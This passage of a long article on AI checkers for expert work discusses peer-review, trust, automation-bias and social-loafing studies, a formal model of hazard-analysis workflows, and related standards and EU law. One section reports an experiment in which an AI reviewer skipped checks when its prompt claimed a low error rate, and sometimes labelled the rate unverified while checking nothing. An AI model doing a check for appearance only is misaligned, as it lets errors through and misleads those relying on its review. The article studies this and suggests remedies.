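Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. So about a third of those revisions would probably have happened without the comments.

The acceptance rate depends heavily on which reviews count. Reviewers who revised their reviews incorporated 12,222 of the 18,322 comments they received, or 67%. That is only 17.5% of all 69,836 comments. Claude Sonnet 3.5 generated the comments and also judged whether reviewers had incorporated them.

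Incorporating a comment didn't always take much thought. One reviewer, who had criticised a paper for testing its method on too few visual tasks, pasted in the comment's two sample questions for the authors almost unchanged. Another reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. After learning from the comment that the paper already contained results for Llama 2, the reviewer kept the criticism but asked about Llama 3 instead, which also counts as incorporating the comment.

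Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues had picked reviews whose reviewers incorporated more than 60% of the comments, so the result is weak evidence about typical reviews. They also did not compare these revisions with the ones that the control group made unprompted.

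Length could also have influenced the judges. Reviewers who revised after receiving comments added an average of 80 words, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which length strongly biased ratings of peer reviews. The same problem arose in Kenya, where clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes.

The effects on what happened next were small:

| | Not selected for comments | Selected for comments |
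|---|---|---|
| Average length of the authors' reply | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's answer | 110 words | 116 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score during the discussion | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The differences in length were statistically significant, but the difference in acceptance was not. In the acceptance row, the right-hand column covers papers with at least one selected review. Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer replies as a sign of greater engagement, but authors might also write more because a reviewer has asked for more.

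The trial did not measure whether the reviewers' criticisms were correct. After an automated comment, a reviewer can describe a supposed gap in a proof more clearly even though the proof has no gap.

### What the ICLR trial implies for hazard assessments

The conference trial has most of the features of a second-pass check. Experts finished a judgement in their own field, a checker commented on it, and the experts alone decided what to change. The judgements also had real consequences, unlike those in most of the medical experiments with written cases.

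A checker that followed the same rules could prompt the engineer with the solvent pump to specify what "leak" means, how much solvent would escape and where it would go. It could not suggest adding reverse flow, because the draft doesn't mention it. It also could not suggest deleting the low-flow switch. It would do little harm, but it would not provide the main benefit of a second check, which is finding hazards the expert overlooked.

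An automated check's questions might still lead the engineer to find a missed hazard. Someone who has to explain where the leaked solvent would go may think about the drum and its vent. The peer-review trial can't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the new criticisms that reviewers thought of while revising.

Reviewers who submitted well before the deadline were also more likely to revise. They had more time, though they may also have been more conscientious. Comments that arrive the evening before an engineer has to sign a hazard assessment will probably have less effect than those that arrive a week earlier.

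### Do clients trust an expert whom an AI has corrected?

The reviewers received the comments in private, so they could accept them without embarrassment. An engineer whose client can see the checker's comments may be less willing to admit a mistake.

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to an adviser's mistake when an AI openly corrects it. In a simulation, 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. For some, the adviser initially missed that a course was invalid. The adviser then found the problem by consulting a rule book or asking an AI to check, or learned of it from an AI that automatically monitored the conversation. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

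After a mistake, participants trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the same adviser again. Correction by the AI did not significantly reduce these effects or raise trust in the AI. Trust in the adviser tended to fall least with automatic monitoring, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

This may make checkers sound worse for experts than they are. Kim and colleagues compared advisers who made a mistake with advisers who made none, but when a checker flags an engineer's mistake, the engineer has already made it. The realistic alternative is that the mistake stays in the document, where the client may discover it later or somebody may get hurt. The experiment had no condition in which the mistake stayed in. Planning courses is also much less serious than storing solvent.

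Still, the result supports showing comments to the engineer first, as the conference did. The company could record the comments and the engineer's responses for auditors without showing the client each correction as it happens.

### Identical grades from an AI and a colleague

People may also treat a comment differently because of who supposedly made it. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers graded a piece of student work with five answers, each marked correct or incorrect. Before grading it, they saw a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggested one was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggested one was too lenient.

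| | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague's suggestion | Average distance from the fair grade, AI's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested grade too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Suggested grade too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade by less when it came from the AI than when it came from a colleague. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the gap was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the correction they made to a colleague's grade. For the lenient grade, the source made no significant difference.

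Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is confusing, because the paper reports that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both situations but also attributes the effect of the harsh AI grade to a higher rating of the AI's ability.

The suggested grade was always three points off, and teachers could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers. The table shows that their own grades were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average. Seeing a wrong grade before choosing their own, as happens in machine-first work, affected teachers much more than the source of that grade did.

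If the pattern carries over to hazard assessments, engineers will challenge a colleague who overstates a risk more readily than an automated checker that does the same. This would lead to unnecessary safeguards more often than to missing ones. But the teachers were also bad at correcting lenient grades, whoever gave them, so the result gives no reason to expect engineers to correct a checker that rates serious hazards too low.

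Labelling a suggestion as AI-generated doesn't have a consistent effect. The label made Danish physicians more sceptical and people guessing a weight from a photograph less sceptical, while for the teachers the effect depended on the direction of the mistake. A company therefore can't assume engineers will be careful with a comment just because they know a machine wrote it.

### Which suggestions people accept

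The number of comments is one of the clearer influences on whether experts accept them. At the conference, reviewers who revised their reviews were more likely to incorporate all of their comments when they had received only a few. Doctors accepted alerts from the screened American list far more often than Saudi prescribers accepted those from a system that produced more than three alerts for every inpatient drug.

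The subject of a comment made little difference to whether reviewers at the conference incorporated it. They incorporated between 14% and 18% of the comments in each of five groups, from requests for more references to suggestions about figures. But most comments in every group were requests for clarification, so this doesn't show that engineers would accept additions, deletions and new ratings equally often.

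Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests letting engineers edit a hazard checker's proposed rows instead of only accepting or rejecting them. But editing could also make engineers more likely to accept a wrong row, because correcting the wording may make them feel that they have checked the content.

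People respond to signs of an adviser's quality. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* lists several from earlier research, including the adviser's past accuracy, expertise, confidence and access to relevant information. Past accuracy is the most useful of these, but engineers rarely learn whether a suggestion about a hazard was right. Confidence is the easiest to notice, but a language model can sound as confident about a bypass pipe that the plant removed last year as about one that is still there.

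A company can therefore raise its acceptance rate without making a single suggestion more accurate, by sending fewer comments, making them easier to accept or describing the checker as excellent. The rate also changes surprisingly little when accuracy does change. It is the sum of two parts:

acceptance rate = (share of suggestions that are right × share of right ones accepted) + (share that are wrong × share of wrong ones accepted)

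Suppose engineers behave like Penda's clinicians, who followed 78% of good red alerts and 60% of bad ones at least partly:

| Share of suggestions that are right | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 92%, as with Penda's red alerts | 77% |
| 37%, as with the best HAZOP worksheets | 67% |
| 19%, as with the worst HAZOP worksheets | 63% |

The checker in the bottom row is wrong four times out of five, yet its acceptance rate is only 14 points lower than the top-row checker's. In practice, engineers would probably become more suspicious of such a bad checker, but only if they noticed its mistakes. A vendor's report that engineers accept two-thirds of its suggestions therefore doesn't show that most of the suggestions are right.

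A low acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. Doctors overrode most of the screened drug alerts, but nearly a third of the overrides that reviewers examined were inappropriate. To interpret an acceptance rate, a company could have independent engineers judge a random sample of accepted and rejected suggestions. It could also plant a few wrong suggestions in a trial, as researchers did with physicians, and count how many its own engineers accept. Somebody would have to remove the planted suggestions before anyone relied on the document.

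## How a second check changes the effort of the first worker

A checker can affect a hazard assessment before making any suggestions. An engineer who knows that a check will follow may search less carefully, expecting the checker to catch whatever the draft misses, or more carefully, to avoid being corrected. Most human-first trials can't show which effect occurs because everyone in them knew that advice was coming. The GPT-4 trial showed no sign of lower effort, but this result relies on a comparison with a separate trial.

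Psychologists call the first possibility social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) explain in *Lean back or lean in?* that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a teammate performs well, and when the teammates' work overlaps. An engineer who signs a hazard assessment is easy to identify, which should reduce loafing. But a good checker that examines the same hazards as the engineer meets the other two conditions.

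### Two people watching one process

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and cross-checking automation*, gave 36 people three tasks modelled on control-room work in a chemical plant. One task was to monitor and cross-check a highly reliable automated process. Some participants did this alone. The others learned that a crewmate would monitor the same process in parallel and that both were responsible for its safety.

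People who believed they had a crewmate cross-checked the automation significantly less than people working alone. The total number of checks by both crew members did not differ significantly from the number one person made alone, though the comparison was too small to rule out a modest gain from the second person.

Those crewmates worked at the same time. In another experiment, which Cymek and colleagues summarise, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person saw that the first made almost no errors, they checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

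In a second-pass check, the engineer writes the draft before the checker runs and can't see what it will find. But an engineer who has used the checker on 20 earlier drafts has some idea of how good it is, and may put less effort into the next draft.

### Equal search time, fewer defects

To find out whether people also loaf when their teammate is a machine, Cymek and colleagues had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and bad soldering. The images were blurry, and students moved a small window of sharp focus over them with the mouse. This let the researchers record how much of each board the students looked at and for how long.

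Some students searched images of boards for defects alone. The others received images on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were complete for the first 240 images, but five defects in the last 80 were unmarked. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five defects, while those working after the robot found 3.3.

Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, spent about the same time on it and said they had put in a lot of effort. Cymek and colleagues therefore suggest that the students who worked after the robot paid less attention to what they were looking at. Parasuraman and Manzey describe the same lapse in people who monitor automation. A company that logs how long engineers spend on their drafts could miss this kind of decline in attention.

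The evidence is not very strong. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The experiment is also only an analogy for first drafts, because the students worked after the machine. They could see its marks while searching and may have assumed that an unmarked board was sound, as some radiologists seem to have done with CAD. An engineer writing a first draft knows that comments will come but has no marks to rely on.

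### Spell checkers and strong writers

An experiment with spelling and grammar software suggests that the most capable people may lose the most from an automated check. Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues had students correct a business letter in Microsoft Word, some with the checker on and others with it off. The letter contained five errors that the software flagged, five that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out"), and five correct passages that it flagged as wrong.

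The Daily Northwestern's *Pitt study fails MS Word grammar spell checker* (2003) gives the average number of errors for the first 33 students:

| | Checker off | Checker on |
|---|---|---|
| Students with higher verbal test scores | 5 | 16 |
| Students with lower verbal test scores | 12.3 | 17 |

The stronger writers' lead shrank from 7.3 errors to one. However, the letter had only 15 places where students could go wrong, so the early report must have counted errors in some other way, perhaps by including new ones that the students introduced.

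The final results, from 65 students, are broken down by the three kinds of error. With the software on, both groups corrected more of the errors that it flagged, but they also wrongly changed more of the correct passages. The stronger writers left in about twice as many of the errors that the software did not flag as they did when working without it, and were no better at finding them than the weaker writers. This resembles the British mammography data, in which CAD seemed to make the most discriminating readers worse at detecting the cancers that were hardest to find.

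The students were editing someone else's letter, and Word underlined its supposed errors from the start. Like the circuit-board experiment, this one shows how people search for errors when they can already see a machine's marks. It provides little evidence about how carefully people write before their work is checked.

*Spelling and grammar checkers* reports a more reassuring result from another 65 students, who each revised two essays with planted errors, one with the checkers and one with a dictionary. The checkers helped them correct surface errors and did not affect their revisions of the content.

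Both results make sense if people relax mainly about the kinds of error they expect the software to catch. Most people know that a spell checker doesn't judge arguments, but it is much less obvious what a language model will overlook in a hazard analysis. An engineer might therefore search less carefully for hazards of every kind. Telling engineers what the checker can't access, such as current drawings or the state of the site, might keep them alert to hazards like the covered vent.

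### Officials whom a machine can overrule

Professional tennis provides better evidence about first judgements, because officials call a ball in or out before seeing the machine's result. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a call, and the camera system Hawk-Eye then shows on a stadium screen where the ball landed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' first calls in 109 matches played without the challenge system and 589 played with it. Hawk-Eye recorded the balls in both sets of matches, so the researchers could also score calls that nobody challenged.

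The officials did not become less accurate overall. For balls within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was about 14% without challenges and 1.1 percentage points lower when players could challenge. The difference was not statistically significant, but with a standard error of 0.8 points, an increase in the error rate of more than about half a point is unlikely.

However, the officials became more likely to call close balls in. The rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it. A wrong "out" call stops play, and if a challenge overturns it, the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it. Almog and colleagues think the officials were trying to avoid that dispute. On serves within 20 mm of the line, which are among the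 hardest calls, the error rate rose by 7.3 points from about 32%.

Tournaments did not adopt challenges at random, so other differences could have contributed to the shift towards "in". When the researchers compared only tournaments with data from both periods, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026 that lets players challenge an umpire's ball and strike calls. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million calls from 2015 to 2026. In 2026, the zone umpires called as strikes moved closer to the automated zone than the earlier trend predicted, but the consistency of their calls mostly followed its earlier trend. After the machine overturned a call, the umpire briefly adjusted similar calls, but the effect did not reliably last until the next game. The league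 also adopted a new definition of the strike zone that year, so the umpires may have been responding to the definition rather than the challenges.

In both sports, officials most clearly changed which way they leaned on close calls, and there was little sign that they tried less hard. Penda's clinicians may have adapted similarly when the share of their first checks that came back red fell. In a hazard review, adapting to the checker helps if its standards are good. If it flags missing hazards but never needless ones, engineers may pad their drafts with unlikely hazards to avoid comments.

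Tennis officials also had a strong incentive to stay careful, because the crowd saw each correction and Hawk-Eye was almost always right. An engineer who gets private comments from an unreliable checker has less to fear. Keeping the comments private makes mistakes easier to admit, but it may also reduce the pressure to draft carefully.

### Announcing an AI check on written work

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) had 208 online workers write captions for 20 photographs. They told some workers that ChatGPT would judge the captions and others that a person would. A caption in the top 30% for its photograph earned a one-dollar bonus.

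Workers who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions (251 characters against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94). For a given length, their captions were of lower quality, whether people or GPT-4o graded them. They were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, based mainly on whether they pasted in text, but tool use did not explain the lower quality.

Comparing captions of the same length can mislead, because the choice of judge also affected length. The longer captions may have been just as good overall. The experiment also had no group without a judge, so it can't show whether people work less hard with an AI check than with no check. The results are more relevant as a warning to companies that want to replace a colleague's review with an automated one.

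In five experiments, psychologists asked about 2,000 people to estimate quantities such as a product's carbon footprint or the number of objects in a picture. Some people expected advice and a chance to revise their estimates, while others did not expect it or thought it unlikely. Expecting advice had no consistent effect on how extreme or how scattered the first estimates were. In two of the experiments, people gave slightly more weight to advice they had expected.

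That is mildly reassuring, but a quick estimate leaves little room for loafing. An engineer can cut the search for hazards short by hours.

Researchers could also test this directly by giving engineers plant drawings with deliberate faults. They could tell half of the engineers that an AI would check their work, then compare the two groups' first drafts. Nobody seems to have done this, although it wouldn't require building a checker.

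### AI reviewers that checked less

A checker's effort can vary too. Software with fixed rules applies the same rules to every draft, but a language model with access to documents may consult more or fewer of them. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested how false information about the quality of the drafts affects such a model.

One model wrote short briefs containing nine financial figures, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then reviewed the briefs. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. According to the prompt, each lookup took three minutes and a missed error would result in ten hours of lost time.

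In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer found every error when the prompt gave the true error rate. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, made none in 29 of 40 reviews, and left a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs.

Instructing the model to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model labeled the rate unverified but did not check anything.

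The reviewer corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so the errors it missed were ones it hadn't looked up. In the circuit-board experiment, by contrast, students looked almost everywhere but overlooked defects in front of them.

The reviewer's behaviour was reasonable given the information in its prompt. A full check took 27 minutes. Skipping it would lose an average of 18 minutes at an error rate of 3%, but 180 minutes at the true rate of 30%.

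Lijo also uses a mathematical model to show why checking less is sometimes sensible. Suppose a reviewer needs an average of five minutes to find an error, ten minutes to fix it, and 600 minutes to deal with the consequences of missing it. To keep the total cost as low as possible, the reviewer should stop once the chance that a draft still contains an unfound error has fallen to:

5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85%

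Checking takes about 18 minutes if 30% of drafts contain an error, and about six minutes if 3% do. Better drafts save time, but just as many errors get through until errors are too rare to be worth checking for. If the reviewer believes that only 3% of drafts contain an error when 30% do, ten times as many errors get through.

An engineer whose hazard assessment will later go to a checker faces a similar choice. Searching less is reasonable for hazards that the checker reliably finds, but it is dangerous if the engineer overestimates the checker, which is easy to do without a complete list of hazards.

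The remedy for the checker is easier. A company should keep claims about the author's experience or past accuracy out of the prompt. Lijo cites research on AI code review in which removing misleading information restored error detection. The company can also require the checker to make certain lookups for every draft and record whether it made them. If the pump checker had been required to open the current drawing before proposing a deletion, it would have had evidence that the bypass was gone.

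## A formal model of human-first and machine-first hazard analysis

Lijo's reviewer could weigh minutes of checking against the loss from a missed error because the prompt gave both numbers. Nobody has such numbers for hazard analysis. In *The Competence Shadow*, the theoretical paper against starting from a machine's list, Siddique assumes plausible values and calculates how well each way of dividing the work would do. The "shadow" is the way an engineer's thinking narrows after they read a machine's analysis.

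In this model, quality is the average share of a system's real hazards that the assessment includes. An engineer working alone has a quality of 0.85, and the machine alone has 0.65.

Siddique assumed every value in the model, including these two, and states that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The results can therefore show which quantities matter most, but they don't predict how any real team would perform.

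| Who does what | Siddique's name for it | Engineers | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer works alone | Human baseline | 1 | 0.85 |
| The machine drafts and the engineer reviews | Serial dependency | 1 | 0.68 |
| Engineers and machine work separately, then someone merges the lists | Independent analysis | 3 | 0.88 |
| The engineer analyses and the machine does auxiliary work | Tool augmentation | 1 | 0.84 |
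| The engineer drafts and the machine then looks for gaps | Human-initiated exploration | 1 | 0.90 |

Tool augmentation limits the machine to tasks that need only knowledge of standards, such as formatting. Siddique expects this to save 30% of the time spent on such tasks. Quality falls slightly below 0.85 because some tasks that look clerical need judgement. If the machine mishandles 3% of them and they affect half the hazards, quality is 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5), or 0.84. If it mishandles 15%, quality is 0.79.

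### When the machine writes first

The machine lists 65 of the 100 hazards, and the model assumes that the engineer keeps them all. The result then depends on how many of the other 35 the engineer finds. An engineer with undiminished ability would find 85% of them, for a total quality of 0.948. Siddique reduces this with four factors:

| What happens to the engineer | Factor | Quality after applying it |
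|---|---|---|
| The machine's list narrows what the engineer considers | 0.8 | 0.888 |
| Checking the list takes 70% of the effort, leaving 30% for the search | 0.3 | 0.721 |
| The engineer drops 30% of findings that the machine's list doesn't contain | 0.7 | 0.700 |
| Managers cut the time for the analysis from 40 hours to 24 | 0.6 | 0.680 |

Written out in full:

quality = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.68

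The product in brackets is about 0.10, so the engineer keeps about a tenth of the usual ability to find hazards and adds only three hazards to the machine's 65.

The attention factor lowers quality the most, and it is probably too low. It implies that 30% of the effort finds 30% as many hazards, but engineers are likely to find the obvious ones early in a search. Still, doubling the factor to 0.6 raises quality only to 0.71. Even if all four factors were 0.9, quality would be 0.845, just below that of the engineer alone. If the machine finds 65% of hazards, Siddique's conclusion about machine-first work doesn't depend much on the exact size of the shadow.

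The quality of a machine-first assessment does depend on the machine. Siddique calculates that the machine must find at least 74% of hazards for machine-first work to match an unaided engineer, but this is a calculation error, and the paper's own formula gives 84%. A team whose machine finds 74% of hazards would meet the stated threshold, but its assessment would have a quality of only 0.76.

Adding reviewers improves a machine's draft only slowly. With Siddique's factors, it would take ten engineers, each searching independently, to bring the draft up to the quality one engineer achieves alone.

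### Shared blind spots in independent work

When engineers and machine work separately, nobody's list influences anyone else's. The main limit is then the hazards that all of them miss. Siddique's calculation for three engineers and a machine is:

quality = 1 − (0.3 × 0.4) − (0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35) = 0.88

The first bracket represents shared blind spots. In effect, the engineers and the machine tend to fail together on 30% of the hazards, and all of them miss 40% of those, or 12% of the total. The second bracket covers the other 70%, where a hazard goes undetected only if the three engineers and the machine each miss it independently. These misses make up less than 0.1% of all hazards.

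Nearly all the loss therefore comes from hazards like the covered vent, and using ten engineers instead of three would not raise the result above 0.88. Time pressure also has little effect. If each of the three engineers lost 15% of their ability to find hazards, quality would fall by less than half a point.

Siddique presents the results as a comparison under consistent parameters, but this one involves three engineers and the others involve one. Three engineers reviewing a machine's draft would reach 0.73 instead of 0.68, so independent work still does much better than machine-first work with the same number of engineers.

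The formula for independent work fails when there is only one engineer. It gives 0.84, less than the 0.85 the engineer achieves alone, although adding the machine's list to the engineer's can't remove any hazards. The formula counts shared blind spots in addition to the 15 hazards in 100 that the engineer misses, when they should be among those 15. If the machine also misses 12 of them, it finds the other three, and the merged list contains 88 of the 100. So 0.88 is a reasonable figure for one engineer and one machine, though not for the reason the paper gives.

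### When the engineer writes first

The calculation for human-first work starts from the engineer's full 0.85 and adds what the machine contributes:

quality = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.898

For 100 hazards, the steps are:

1. The engineer finds 85 and misses 15.
2. The machine could find 65% of the missing ones, or about 9.8.
3. The engineer's draft narrows the machine's search, and 30% of these finds are lost. About 6.8 remain.
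4. The engineer accepts 70% of them, which adds 4.8 hazards.

Siddique calls the loss in the third step reverse anchoring. Everett and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-4's lists of diagnoses moved towards the physicians' drafts. Running the checker on the drawings before it sees the draft might remove this loss and raise quality to 0.918. Persuading the engineer to accept every correct suggestion would have the same effect in the model, because both factors are 0.70. In practice, it would probably also make the engineer accept more wrong ones.

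### How much lost effort cancels the gain

Human-first work, as Siddique defines it, is exposed to time pressure, but the formula has no term for this. It assumes that the engineer's draft is as good as it would be without a checker. A manager who has bought a checker may allow less time for the draft, and an engineer who expects comments may search less carefully, although the evidence that people search less carefully before an automated check is limited and mixed.

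Either effect is easy to add. The three factors 0.70, 0.70 and 0.65 multiply to about 0.32, which is the chance that the check fills any given gap. The calculation becomes:

quality = draft + (1 − draft) × 0.32

Suppose the draft keeps only 85% of its usual quality, the figure Siddique suggests for time pressure in independent work. The draft then contains 72 hazards, and the check raises the total to 81, which is fewer than the 85 the engineer would have found working alone. The check recovers only about a third of the hazards the engineer misses, so the combined result is no better than working alone once the draft falls below about 92% of its usual quality, or contains fewer than 78 hazards.

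The right comparison depends on why the draft got worse. A company that would have shortened the schedule anyway is better off with the check, since 0.81 is higher than 0.72. The checker does harm only if it causes the shorter schedule or the weaker search.

The share of correct suggestions that the engineer accepts also matters. The next table compares the assumed 0.70 with the two rates at which clinicians followed red alerts in the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues. The table's figures are illustrations and do not appear in Siddique's paper.

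| Share of correct suggestions accepted | Quality with a full-effort draft | Quality if the draft keeps 85% | Share the draft must keep to match an engineer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.195 (followed fully) | 0.863 | 0.747 | 98% |
| 0.70 (Siddique's assumption) | 0.898 | 0.811 | 92% |
| 0.768 (followed at least partly) | 0.902 | 0.819 | 91% |

At the lower rate, the check adds little more than one hazard in 100, so almost any loss of effort outweighs the gain. The upper rate is generous because it counts partly followed alerts as complete successes. The Kenyan rates also include alerts that gave bad advice, but the rates for good advice alone are almost identical. More importantly, the clinicians were responding to pop-ups about patients in front of them, and engineers reading comments at a desk could accept a much larger or smaller share.

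Losing draft quality has a larger effect than changing the acceptance rate, though comparing the table's rows hides this. A 15% loss of quality removes between eight and twelve points, while raising acceptance from the lowest rate to the highest adds about four points to a full-effort draft.

### Blind spots and better machines

In Siddique's results, human-first work (0.90) scores slightly higher than independent work (0.88), but only because the human-first formula leaves out shared blind spots. The formula assumes that the machine is as likely to find the hazards the engineer missed as the ones the engineer found. If the engineer misses 15 hazards in 100 and the machine misses 12 of the same ones, the check can add at most three. Reverse anchoring and rejected suggestions reduce that gain to 1.5 hazards, for a quality of 0.865.

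On the same assumptions, independent work does better than human-first work, because the same engineer and machine contribute to both, but in independent work the draft doesn't influence the machine. Human-first work produces less to sort through, because the machine can omit hazards already in the draft.

A much better machine would also change the ranking. In the model, machine-first work overtakes human-first work once the machine finds about 91% of hazards, because its list then contains more hazards than the engineer's, and the engineer keeps everything on it. The GPT-4 trial, in which the AI outscored the physicians, is consistent with this.

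Nobody knows how close current models are to 91%. The HAZOP experiments measured the share of a model's scenarios that were valid, but the formula uses the share of real hazards that the model finds. A model whose scenarios were all valid could still miss most of the real hazards.

### Losses that the model does not count

In Siddique's human-first formula, a check can only add correct hazards, so the formula cannot represent the most damaging outcome in the pump example, the wrongly deleted low-flow switch.

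Consider a small plant with 20 real hazards:

| | Hazards in the assessment | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's draft | 17.0 | 0.850 |
| After the engineer accepts correct additions | 18.0 | 0.898 |
| After the engineer also accepts one wrong deletion | 17.0 | 0.848 |

The check adds 0.96 hazards on average, so one wrong deletion cancels the benefit. In the table, a deletion means the loss of one hazard from the assessment. Deleting a safeguard may be worse, because the plant would then have one fewer protection against a recognised hazard.

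For plants of any size, the break-even point is about 5 correct entries withdrawn per 100 real hazards. This is close to the 6% rate of negative consultations in the study of a computerised diagnostic system. A hazard checker that mostly proposes additions should cause fewer correct entries to be withdrawn, but one that freely proposes deletions could plausibly reach the break-even point.

False alarms do not affect quality in the model either. An assessment with 18 real hazards and 200 imaginary ones gets the same score as one with the 18 alone. In practice, the imaginary hazards would make the serious entries harder to find. A fairer model would also subtract the time spent checking false alarms from the time available for searching.

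The model also counts each hazard only as found or missed, whatever the assessment records about it. If the engineer accepts the row about reverse flow with a severity rating that is far too low, the quality score rises even though the plant may never fit the non-return valve. The model weights all hazards equally, so a splash of solvent on a glove counts as much as a fire.

False reassurance is easier to include in the model. An engineer who gets three comments and skips a final walk round the drum has in effect handed in a weaker draft. However, the formula would understate the harm, because it assigns the checker about a one-in-three chance of repairing the omission, and the actual chance is close to zero for a covered vent that appears nowhere in the drawings.

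Finally, the model holds the factors fixed, although people learn. Siddique suspects that the shadow is strong when a tool is new, weakens as engineers become aware of it, and may grow again as they become complacent. The model would need a separate set of values for each period to represent this.

### Qualifying the workflow as well as the tool

Safety engineers already have procedures for tool qualification, which means gathering evidence that software is reliable enough for its job. Siddique argues that this isn't enough for AI assistants, since the same tool gives 0.68 in one arrangement and 0.90 in another, and that companies should also qualify the workflow by showing that the way engineers use the tool doesn't make the analysis worse.

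The strongest reason is that an incomplete list can cause harm even if it contains no errors. Tool qualification usually involves checking whether the output might be wrong and whether a person would notice. A list of ten real hazards passes that test, even if it leads the engineer to stop looking for an eleventh.

The finished document doesn't reveal which workflow produced it. Two FMEA tables can look identical although engineers reasoned through one and only edited the other. Siddique therefore proposes that independent assessors ask about the process:

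- Which division of work did the team use for each activity?
- If the machine wrote first, is there evidence that it was good enough for this not to lower quality?
- Where did each safety claim come from, and did a person do more than edit it?

A company could answer the first and last of these from its records if the software saves the engineer's draft before showing any comments and logs each change. The middle one is much harder because it requires knowing what share of hazards the machine and the engineer each find. Some machines that meet the paper's 0.74 threshold would still lower quality.

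Siddique also wants companies to treat the time allowed for an analysis as a safety decision. When a machine produces a draft in minutes, managers have a reason to shorten the schedule. Any loss of quality is invisible in the document, so they may shorten the schedule again. A minimum time for the first draft may be the easiest of the proposals to enforce, although the circuit-board experiment suggests that spending more time does not guarantee attention.

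### The unfinished standard on AI and functional safety

Siddique criticises the standard ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, whose Annex C covers AI-based software tools. According to Siddique, the annex treats a tool's outputs as either correct or incorrect and assumes a single workflow in which AI generates output and people review it.

In June 2026, ISO listed this standard as a committee draft still under development. Voting and comments on that draft had closed, but the final text could still address the order of work. The existing publication on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report that describes risks and methods, while the new standard will set requirements.

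The document would probably cover a checker of hazard analyses. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists three subjects for it: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions. Reviewing a HAZOP used to decide whether a pump needs a low-flow switch fits the third subject fairly well. The document's requirements would apply alongside existing functional safety standards.

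ISO's list also includes ISO/IEC 42105, which gives guidance on human oversight of AI systems. It had reached the final draft stage and may be a better place for rules about whether the human or the machine works first.

### Whether Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies

European law mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on the system's output. It emphasizes systems that, like a hazard checker, give people information or recommendations for their decisions.

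But Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and an ordinary checker of written hazard analyses is probably not one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two conditions for systems connected with regulated products such as machinery, lifts and medical devices. The AI must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment.

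Under the guidelines, a safety component is part of the product, or is meant to be. The pump checker runs on an engineer's computer and reads a document, so it is not part of the pump. By contrast, an AI that monitored the tank and stopped the pump before the tank overflowed would perform a safety function, since the guidelines give a safe stop as an example of one.

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, define a safety function by the purpose that the provider intends, and exclude systems intended solely for user assistance or automation. This makes it harder to argue that a checker has a safety function because its vendor advertises it as a way to prevent accidents. Even a checker whose stated purpose was accident prevention would also have to be a component of something.

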